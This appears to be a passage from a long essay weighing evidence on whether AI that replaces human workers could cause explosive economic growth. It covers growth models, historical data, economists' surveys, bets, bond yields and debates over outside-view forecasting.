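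Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including their sources of energy, education, finance and organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because all of them would have had to change together. Garfinkel answered that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that some probably caused others. For instance, high wages in England may have encouraged inventors to save labour by using cheap coal.

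Garfinkel's statistical test, which used population estimates up to 1700, did not settle the matter, because it found that B could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which would need a B of 1. But most of the range is above zero, and any B above zero eventually leads to an explosion.

Roodman's close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks. He reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions, but only a fifth should fall there if the model were right. The ancient figures may be unnaturally smooth because historians filled the gaps with educated guesses. The model does worse where the data are better. Roodman acknowledges that a deviation as large as the 19th-century growth surge had only about a 10% chance under the model, and that the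 model did not predict the stable growth of recent decades.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the period since 1500 but generous for the millennia before it. If growth rose in a single jump instead of accelerating over the long run, another jump would still be possible, as Davidson points out, but there would be no trend suggesting an explosion this century.

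### Why the acceleration stopped

If growth had kept accelerating smoothly, it would already have exploded. In the equation without shocks, each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. The rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500 years, so growth would have reached 30% in the 1950s.

Davidson explains the break by the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries become richer. This shift ended the loop in which more food supported more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, people in rich countries used extra output to live better and had fewer children. The dates fit fairly well. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown more slowly than a smooth acceleration predicts, and families there had begun to shrink soon before. World output began to fall behind the prediction in about 1960, shortly before world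 population growth peaked.

The best evidence that more people produce more ideas comes from the economist Michael Kremer. He compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population 10,000 years earlier, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

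Steady growth in the United States is harder to explain this way. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. A likely explanation is that the number of researchers kept growing quickly, because a larger share of people went into research and other countries contributed ideas. Because that share cannot rise forever, Davidson expects growth to slow this century if AI does not replace human workers.

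AI workers would restore the old loop, because more output could again pay for more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu note that in research-based models, the fastest long-run growth should be about as fast as population can grow, or roughly 3% a year. AI workers could make the loop much faster, because factories could produce chips and robots much more quickly than people can raise children.

The history of economic growth supports the claim that AI workers could cause explosive growth more than it supports any particular date. If population growth drove the past acceleration, AI workers could plausibly restart it, but we can't tell from past output when such AI will exist. Extending Roodman's curve to 2043 without considering AI ignores the best explanation for why the world left the curve, which is that population growth slowed.

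### A tenfold rise or a three-point rise?

In his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones objected to comparing growth rates by dividing one by another. Growth of 3% is ten times 0.3%, a hundred times 0.03%, and infinitely many times the zero growth of some earlier periods. By that logic, history would make even infinite growth seem possible. Measured in percentage points, growth rose by about 3 points whichever of these starting rates is used, and nothing close to a rise of 27 points has ever happened.

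Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He suggested counting only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, which excludes periods of zero growth. His reply shows that a tenfold rise is possible, but not that multiplying is the right way to extend the record. Davidson acknowledges that his model would predict explosive growth much later if it added past changes instead of multiplying by them.

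To show how extreme 30% growth would be, Jones also noted that 25 years of it would make people about 1,000 times richer (strictly, about 700 times). Americans today are about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation, so the gain would be several times larger than all the gains in human history. Davidson answered that much past progress went into feeding more people, which does not show up in income per person. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he also suggested that much of the growth could come from raising everyone to the living standard of the rich. Matching people who now spend $1 million a year would raise average income about 100-fold.

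Jones was not convinced, because poor countries fail to use many existing technologies. Corruption, conflict and weak property rights hold them back, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage of skilled workers, who often earn high salaries when they move to poorer countries.

By the end, their views were closer than their starting positions suggest. Jones still found sustained growth of 30% a year extreme, since a century of it would make people 250 billion times richer, but he accepted that a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible. Explosive growth requires only one year at that rate, so his strongest objections apply to the much bolder claim that such growth would be sustained.

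### Davidson's probability

Davidson calls the forecast of steady growth the "standard story" and the forecast of continued acceleration the "explosive growth story". He trusts the standard story more for the next few decades and gives the explosive growth story more weight over longer periods. Anyone who distrusts both should accept what he calls the "ignorance story", which holds that growth has risen sharply before for reasons nobody fully understands, so we should not rule out another rise.

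In the main text he puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, which is a minimum. An appendix gives his actual estimate of about 30%, calculated as follows:

1. The chance of AI that can do any remote job by 2080 is about 45%.
2. The chance that AI able to replace workers would tend to cause explosive growth is about 80%.
3. The chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it is about 75%.

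Multiplying the last two gives 60%, his estimate of the chance of explosive growth if such AI arrives in time. Multiplying that by the 45% chance that it does gives 27%, and he adds about one point for explosive growth from some other cause. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but the conditional figure is 60%.

His 30% probability is also for a more demanding event than a single explosive year. World income per person would have to grow by over 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. He gives a higher probability, about 40%, to growth that never rises significantly and averages less than 1.5%.

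Davidson warns that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. The 45% now looks like the most outdated part of the calculation, because he based it mainly on Cotra's report, which greatly underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Raising the 45% to 80% would bring the total to about 48%. The 80% in the second step depends partly on history, because one reason he prefers idea-based growth models is that they explain the long acceleration. That reason is weaker if Garfinkel is right about the ancient data.

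### The chance of another bottleneck

Erdil and Besiroglu use the history of economic growth to estimate how likely it is that something unforeseen would stop the growth rate from rising tenfold. Growth has risen from roughly 0.1% to 3% a year, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and they count one new bottleneck during that rise, for which the demographic transition is the obvious candidate. They then apply Laplace's rule, a method for estimating the chance of an event from very few observations.

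In a version of the rule for events that can happen at any point, one event over a stretch of length T implies that the chance of at least one more over a further stretch t is

t / (T + t)

Growth has to rise by one more order of magnitude to go from 3% to 30%, so t is 1. With T at 1.5, the chance of another bottleneck on the way is 1/2.5, or 40%.

Small changes in the assumptions produce quite different answers:

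| Assumption | Chance of another bottleneck |
|---|---|
| One bottleneck in 1.5 orders of magnitude | 40% |
| One bottleneck in 2 orders (0.03% to 3%) | 33% |
| One bottleneck in 1 order (0.3% to 3%) | 50% |
| Two bottlenecks in 1.5 orders | 64% |
| One bottleneck in 1.5 orders, with every underlying frequency equally likely beforehand | 64% |

A single bottleneck is also consistent with almost any true frequency. Across a standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency, the chance of another bottleneck ranges from about 2% to 98%. The rule's 40% estimate therefore also depends on an assumption about which frequencies were likely before that bottleneck was observed.

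It also assumes that bottlenecks are equally likely at every stage of acceleration. That is doubtful, because going from 3% to 30% growth would require people to build power stations, mines and ports faster than in any earlier acceleration. But an economy full of AI workers might be better than any earlier one at removing bottlenecks. And if growth rose in a single jump, as Garfinkel suspects, there was no long, steady acceleration over which to count bottlenecks.

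The 40% is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the obstacles, and a good reason not to treat explosive growth as certain even if AI can do all work. But it is too imprecise to show that Davidson's 25% for an unexpected bottleneck, which he reached after very little research, is too low.

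## Why do economists, forecasters and AI researchers still disagree?

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to nearly thirty. Economists make most of the low estimates, and people close to the AI industry make most of the high ones. Both groups know the growth models, the slow spread of electricity and the long history of accelerating growth, but draw different conclusions from them.

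### The range of forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates from 2023 to 2025. Ten of them expect AI to add at most 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, including those from the OECD, the IMF, Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Two more expect between 2.5 and 3 points. The other two are far higher, with growth reaching about 18% a year in a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30% by 2035 in GATE, Epoch AI's simulation.

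Some of these estimates are conditional calculations, and others are forecasts. Korinek and Suh's 18% is conditional on AI taking over all human work within 20 years. GATE's 30% comes from the model's default settings, and Erdil, its lead author, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Most of the low estimates are forecasts for the next decade that consider AI tools that help with some tasks. An economist could accept both kinds without contradiction, and Korinek co-wrote one of the moderate estimates as well as one of the highest.

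The low estimates also agree partly because they share a method. The IMF's estimate for Europe and another presented at the European Central Bank use adapted versions of a calculation that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, made for the United States. The Penn Wharton estimate uses one of his key numbers. If his method is wrong, several of the other estimates will be wrong too.

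### How Acemoglu arrives at 0.07 points

Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest in the collection. In the April 2024 draft of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he reached it in four steps:

1. AI could do or help with about 20% of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each task. His total implies that labour makes up about 57% of a task's cost, so the overall saving is about 15%.
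4. A 15% saving on 4.6% of the economy raises total factor productivity by 0.71%, or about 0.07% a year.

The last step uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of output. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate of the total ten-year productivity gain to 0.53%, because early trials of AI had tested tasks that are easy to learn.

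The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, so it is a weak guide to what firms will do with language models. But a higher figure would not change the result much. If firms used AI for every task in the 20%, productivity would rise by about 3% over the decade. If AI saved 15% on every task in the economy, the gain would be 15%, or 1.4% a year.

In this calculation, the saving on each task is too small to produce explosive growth, whatever share of tasks AI performs. AI that replaced workers entirely would save far more, but Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable argument against a boom from the AI tools of 2023, but it has almost no bearing on the conditional claim.

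### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar calculation but lets AI improve. In its model, AI's effect on productivity depends on how many tasks AI can affect, how much of that work people actually do with it, and how large the gain is each time. The last row shows the growth rates Coyle reports in her essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy.

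| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| US GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. In their extreme scenario, the share of all work done with AI reaches 30% by 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. They give no probabilities for the scenarios and say that none is a prediction.

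Growth of 15% could not last long in this model because AI affects only cognitive tasks, which make up 62% of the total. If the gain per task stayed at its 2030 level, extending AI to all the remaining cognitive work would only about double the productivity gain already achieved. The extreme scenario is therefore a large, rapid, one-time rise in productivity.

The model leaves out robots and most of the feedback from AI to research, so it may well understate growth. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *What will our economic future look like?*, AI systems that improve themselves would probably drive the extreme scenario. But AI's abilities in 2030 are an assumption of the model, so its results are not evidence that such self-improvement will happen.

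### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast American growth directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave their overall forecast and then a forecast for each of three scenarios:

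- In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

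AI's work counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The rapid scenario therefore comes fairly close to the condition that AI can do nearly all work. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate scenario a 47% chance.

The table shows each group's median forecast for average yearly growth over five years.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
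|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative, because the earlier period is mostly over before AI reaches the level described. Even for the late 2040s, the typical economist saw only about a one in ten chance of growth above 7% in the rapid scenario. The typical economist therefore directly rejects the conditional claim, or at least a version in which AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all.

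The AI experts were only somewhat more optimistic, so people who predict 30% growth seem to be unusual even among AI professionals. However, the survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, so it may have missed many people who predict such growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. They expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, and they expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to offset some of the gains. Several noted that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

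These reasons for expecting delay are more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. An economist who expects AI to take 20 years to spread should expect much of the gain to arrive in the 2040s, but the median forecast for 2050 is hardly higher than the one for 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

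Surveys suggest that the public doesn't readily turn beliefs about AI into beliefs about growth. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, which implies average growth of more than 3% a year to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked a sample of the public about growth directly, the answer was 2.4%. The two surveys questioned different people several months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

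### Do they disagree about AI or about its effects?

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, not about economics. Coey instead attributes most of the divide to economists taking weak links much more seriously than AI researchers do.

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's view by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

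| Source of variance in growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

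By this measure, disagreement about AI's effects matters about fifty times as much as disagreement about its progress. Both are small compared with the uncertainty individual economists report.

The fiftyfold difference partly reflects how little the economists expect AI to raise growth. Their median growth forecast for 2025–29 is less than a percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than overall, so raising that scenario's probability from 7% to 20% would barely change their forecasts. For someone who expects 30% growth in the rapid scenario and 2% otherwise, the same change would raise the average forecast from 4% to 7.6%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who accept the explosive growth models, even if Karger and colleagues are right about economists.

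The method has other weaknesses. Two people imagining "rapid progress" can picture different AI systems, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. Karger and colleagues capped the pooled forecasts at 10% growth to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the results. The cap is sensible for most purposes, but with it the analysis can't show how much people disagree about explosive growth.

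Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more in the 2022 XPT tournament, where the experts gave a probability 4.2 times as high as the superforecasters did for a year of growth above 15% by 2070. Very roughly, different views on whether AI could replace human labour by then account for a factor of 1.9, and different views on its effects account for a factor of 2.2. The disagreement about effects therefore explains slightly more than half of the gap.

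More recent evidence also suggests that the disagreement is about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of another expert panel from February 2026, which thought rapid AI progress was more likely but made similar economic forecasts. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, yet they expect growth of only 4–5%. Better AI may therefore do little to settle the argument until its effects appear in the growth figures.

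### Two attempts to reach agreement

In the XPT, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts had to explain their forecasts and read each other's arguments, and they could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand the opposing case. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay in Asterisk by the economist Matt Clancy, reports that the two groups still disagreed afterwards. At the start, the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median expert gave 25%. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, and the experts' was still 25%.

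Clancy describes all 80 experts as AI experts, but the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and many of the experts specialised in those. The 25% therefore doesn't measure the views of AI researchers alone. Few participants can have studied economic growth in much depth, because they had dozens of questions to answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive method called an adversarial collaboration. Over two months, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either, which shows that intensive discussion can fail to produce agreement about AI. But the project was about the risk of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100, and nobody has tried the same thing with explosive economic growth.

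### Weak arguments and strong priors

Clancy, who doubts that growth will explode, thinks both sides' arguments fail to change minds because they are weak evidence. He says people's priors, the probabilities they give something before hearing a particular argument, come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. A weak argument should not change such a prior much. His example is Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can easily favour the assumptions that fit what they already believe.

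Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, evidence that is twice as likely to appear if growth will explode as it is if growth won't doubles the odds of explosive growth. That would move someone from 5% to about 10%, and someone else from 25% to 40%. To move a superforecaster from 2.5% to the experts' 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely to appear if growth will explode.

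Clancy admits that his explanation is close to a tautology if a strong argument just means one that changes minds. People can also reject strong arguments because they distrust whoever makes them, or because changing their minds in public would embarrass them. Still, his explanation fits the survey results fairly well. Forecasters have recently seen AI systems gain new abilities, and the February panel was more willing than Karger and colleagues' respondents to expect rapid progress. But forecasters have not seen a comparable change in economic growth.

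Clancy and Besiroglu's 2023 debate in Asterisk shows how priors and arguments interact. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% if AI that can do most or all human tasks arrives, and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

They disagreed most about what to conclude from past automation. Clancy pointed out that machines had replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and that rising wages gave firms increasing reason to automate the remaining jobs. Yet American growth stayed at about 2% throughout. He suggested a simple model to explain this. Machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the displaced researchers help with the rest, but each task also takes 1% more work every year, so progress stays steady. In this model, growth would speed up only if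 automation became much faster or complete.

Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably need faster or complete automation, and argued that AI would bring it. In the past, engineers had to design a machine for each task and firms had to reorganise around it, but developers can improve an AI system at many tasks at once by training it with more computation. Clancy replied that computation for training had risen 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on growth. That counts against the view that growth rises in step with computation, but not against Besiroglu's view that most of the effect would come only once AI could do most tasks.

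Clancy then listed many possible obstacles: crops need time to grow, clinical trials need time to run, builders need permits, and audiences want human performers. He expected these obstacles to prevent explosive growth together, though he did not think any one of them would do so alone. Besiroglu answered that researchers could run experiments in parallel, and that a scarce material would matter only if it were vital, hard to replace and hard to produce in larger quantities. Clancy found many of these answers speculative, but his own list was speculative too, because neither of them could show how much any obstacle would slow growth.

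By the end, Besiroglu thought that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable, so the bottom of his range was close to the top of Clancy's. They still differed mainly in how far they trusted reasoning about unfamiliar situations. Clancy suggested that his distrust of such reasoning also explained his doubts about AI itself. If intelligence is little help in predicting things far beyond past experience, a very intelligent machine may change the world less than people expect. However, explosive growth in the models depends on a very large number of AI workers about as good as people, not on AI with unusual foresight.

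### What a bet reveals

A bet gives people a financial reason to be honest about their beliefs. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, made on the social network X in August 2026, consists of three bets at odds of 4 to 1. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* requires US real GDP per person to be at least 15% higher in some quarter up to the end of 2033 than the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year earlier. The bet uses official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and settles as soon as a release meets this condition. If the release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions do not reopen the bet. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has to deposit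 money in advance.

The odds imply a 20% probability, but nobody involved has to believe that figure. If they care only about the money, the fast-growth side should think the chance is higher and the other side should think it is lower. If Moll put his chance of losing at 5%, for example, he would expect to gain $7,500 on average.

The 20% also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner in either case. After an economic explosion, most people might be much richer, and an extra dollar would then matter less to them. Suppose a dollar after an explosion is worth k times as much as a dollar without one. At these odds, both sides break even when the probability of explosive growth is

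1 / (1 + 4k)

| Value of a dollar after an explosion (k) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 33% |
| 1/4 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 71% |

If k is 1/2, someone who thinks explosive growth has a 30% chance should be willing to bet against it at these odds. Bets can therefore make explosive growth look less likely than the bettors think it is.

The correction is probably modest here, because the bet can settle after one year of 15% growth. If the winners were 50% richer by then and valued each extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth, k would be 2/3 and the break-even probability would be 27%. The correction could be much larger for Caplan and Barnett's bet on 30% world growth by 2043.

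Money could also be worth more to a bettor in a boom. Someone who expected AI to take their job would need the winnings more, so k might be above 1. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, and he might think such work would be especially valuable by then. Also, only five people made these bets, and one of them put up two thirds of the money. The bets show that informed people hold opposing views strongly enough to stake money on them, but they are weak evidence of which view is right.

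### What interest rates reveal

Bond markets combine the beliefs of far more people. In a 2023 essay, which they later developed into the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates should already be high if investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, real interest rates (rates after inflation) have to rise. In a standard model,

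real interest rate = δ + γg

where g is expected growth in people's spending, δ measures their impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer. If δ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. An expectation that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, because nobody would benefit from their savings.

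Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used data from many countries to show that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. In early 2023 the real yield on 30-year American government bonds was only about 1.5%. They concluded that markets did not expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction within the next few decades.

This argument largely avoids the problem that money loses value after a growth explosion. An investor who thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before growth speeds up. Share prices would be harder to interpret, because an AI boom would raise some companies' profits while higher interest rates would reduce what investors would pay for those profits.

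Even a substantial chance of explosive growth would raise long-term rates only slightly. Suppose investors assign a probability p that people will be vastly richer, or dead, before a bond matures in T years. The repayment would be worth almost nothing to them in those cases, so they will pay about (1 − p) times the normal price. This raises the bond's yield by about −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of an explosion or extinction before the bond matures | Rise in the yield of a 30-year bond | Rise in the yield of a 10-year bond |
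|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 23 points |

Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within 30 years, but much weaker evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance. The standard model is also too inaccurate to detect the small effect that a 20% chance would have on interest rates. With the values above, it predicts a real rate of 3% for ordinary growth, twice the actual yield in early 2023. A rise of one percentage point in the yield could mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth to about 25%, or just that they were worried about government debt.

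Interest rates also depend on who expects to become richer. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. The evidence linking growth to interest rates comes from economies with ordinary growth, so applying it to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the data, as the growth models do.

Investors may also know no more about explosive growth than anyone else. Bond traders are good at judging next year's inflation because they soon find out whether they were right, but none has seen an economy run by AI workers. If they take their long-run growth forecasts from economists like those in Karger and colleagues' survey, low interest rates mostly reflect those economists' opinion and add little independent evidence.

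## How much weight should models and past experience each get?

People disagree about explosive growth partly because they disagree about how to forecast it. In growth models, an explosion is a serious possibility once AI can replace workers, but judging by the record of earlier technologies, it looks very unlikely. A forecaster who takes both seriously has to decide how much weight to give each, and nearly all the evidence on how to weigh them comes from much more ordinary forecasting questions.

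### Where the outside view has worked

Outside views have a good record in planning, where forecasts like those of Kahneman's curriculum team are often too optimistic. Planners tend to imagine the steps of a project and forget the delays, whereas records of finished projects include delays from every cause. Suppose a city has built 40 tram lines and 30 of them opened at least a year late. An engineer who can't predict what will go wrong with the next line can still estimate about a 75% chance that it will open at least a year late.

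The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran large forecasting tournaments on world politics and economics. He found that good forecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases, and then adjust it for the details of the case at hand. Citing his work, Sarma and colleagues report that on well-specified questions, the combined forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts.

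Most of Tetlock's questions had an answer within about a year, and many had precedents. Someone forecasting whether a president will lose office within six months can count how often that has happened to presidents in similar trouble. Forecasters also soon learned whether they had been right, so they could drop habits that didn't work. Explosive growth has no precedents, and forecasts of it can't be checked quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events. Nobody has data showing whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject but have no record of forecasting it, or to superforecasters, whose record is on other subjects.

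The record of past AI forecasts also gives some reason to distrust predicted dates. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing. Erdil's 2025 forecast of 20 years for AI that can do every remote job falls within that range. This evidence is limited, because the data set is small and the expected wait on Metaculus has shrunk greatly since 2020. It also has no bearing on the conditional claim, which doesn't say when such AI will arrive.

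### Which past cases count?

The base rate for explosive growth depends heavily on the choice of reference class, as Laplace's rule shows. If something happened in s of n past cases, the basic version of the rule puts its chance in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2).

| Past cases | How many made growth several times faster | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers | 0 of 4 | 17% |
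| Fifty important inventions since 1900 | 0 of 50 | 2% |
| Farming and the Industrial Revolution | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The 75% is the least reliable of these figures. People single out farming and the Industrial Revolution because growth sped up afterwards, so counting only those two guarantees a high success rate. A fair list would include every change that might have seemed equally promising at the time, but nobody has compiled one.

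The low figures have a different weakness, because none of the inventions could do most of what a worker does. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a new technology is generally unlikely to cause explosive growth. For example, they would not expect fusion reactors to cause it even if they became cheap, though the reactors would be valuable. They make an exception for AI because it would turn labour into an input that can be accumulated.

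Promoters of a new technology can usually find a reason why it is different. Erdil and Besiroglu's reason is better than most, since the same growth models don't predict explosive growth from fusion. How strong it needs to be depends on the forecaster's starting probability. To move a forecaster from 17% to 50%, the evidence would have to be five times as likely if AI will cause explosive growth as if it won't. Starting from 2%, it would have to be about fifty times as likely. Two people who agree about the models can therefore reach very different conclusions because one of them counted more inventions when setting a starting probability.

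### Kokotajlo's case against the term

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people should stop using the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he explains that it originally meant forecasting from a reference class. People now apply it to many other methods as well, and his impression is that only about 20% of uses still have the original meaning. The table applies some of his categories to the debate about growth.

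| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Roodman's curve through 12,000 years of world output | The result depends on the equation and on uncertain early data |
| Analogy | AI as the next electricity, or as the next Industrial Revolution | There are few cases, and they are only loosely similar |
| Deference | Surveys of economists, or long-term interest rates | The people consulted may have no better evidence |
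| Distrust of strange conclusions | Dismissing a 50-fold rise in output in 15 years as absurd | Today's growth would have sounded absurd in 1600 |
| Intuitive prior | Starting at 5% before hearing any argument | Nobody can check where the number came from |

Kokotajlo objects that these methods get unearned credibility from the track record of reference-class forecasting. He thinks a real reference class needs a fairly large sample of cases that closely resemble the one in question. By that standard, the two economic revolutions and the four inventions are only analogies, and the 75% and 17% above are much less reliable than the tram engineer's 75%.

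The methods also overlap. A survey, the bond market and common sense may all reflect the same century of 2% growth, so citing them as three outside views may count the same evidence three times.

Kokotajlo also rejects the popular method of adding up several outside and inside views with weights chosen by intuition. He says this is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments. He doesn't offer another formula, and he thinks every method on his lists is useful in some situations.

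Some readers defended the term "outside view". One replied that people also misuse the word "truth", which is no reason to give it up, and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their own forecasts. Another suggested that outside views look for patterns and inside views look for causes. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine how much to trust a forecast. Cotra's report on biological anchors appears on both of Kokotajlo's lists, since it extends trends in computation and also contains a detailed model of how AI develops. Kokotajlo recommends naming the method, which at least helps readers know which weaknesses to check for.

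### Obstacles that the models leave out

Inside views also have a weakness, because a model can include only the obstacles somebody has thought of. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population would tend to outgrow the food supply, keeping most people poor. His theory fitted thousands of years of history, but he did not foresee the demographic transition, which began within about a century.

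Models of AI and growth could fail in the same way. Suppose the models omit ten obstacles, each with an independent 3% chance of preventing explosive growth. Few economists would model an obstacle so unlikely to matter, but the chance that at least one of the ten would prevent explosive growth is 26%.

The models' agreement is no reason to worry less about such obstacles, because all of the models leave out the same ones. The models are much better evidence on the questions they cover, such as whether returns to investment would fall quickly once AI could do the work.

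Outside checks have also been rare. Sarma and colleagues note that single teams or individuals built most of the influential models of AI progress, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for errors in the code. Climate models get far more of this kind of scrutiny.

Omissions can make a forecast too cautious as well as too bold. For example, Cotra's model underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. But if a model predicts explosive growth, an unexpected obstacle could prevent it, while a favorable surprise could do little more than bring it forward. If a model predicts 3% growth, the surprises that matter most are those that would raise growth. In both cases, the true chance of explosive growth is probably less extreme than the model suggests.

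### How Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to block explosive growth. On their scale, "unlikely" means 10–33% and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

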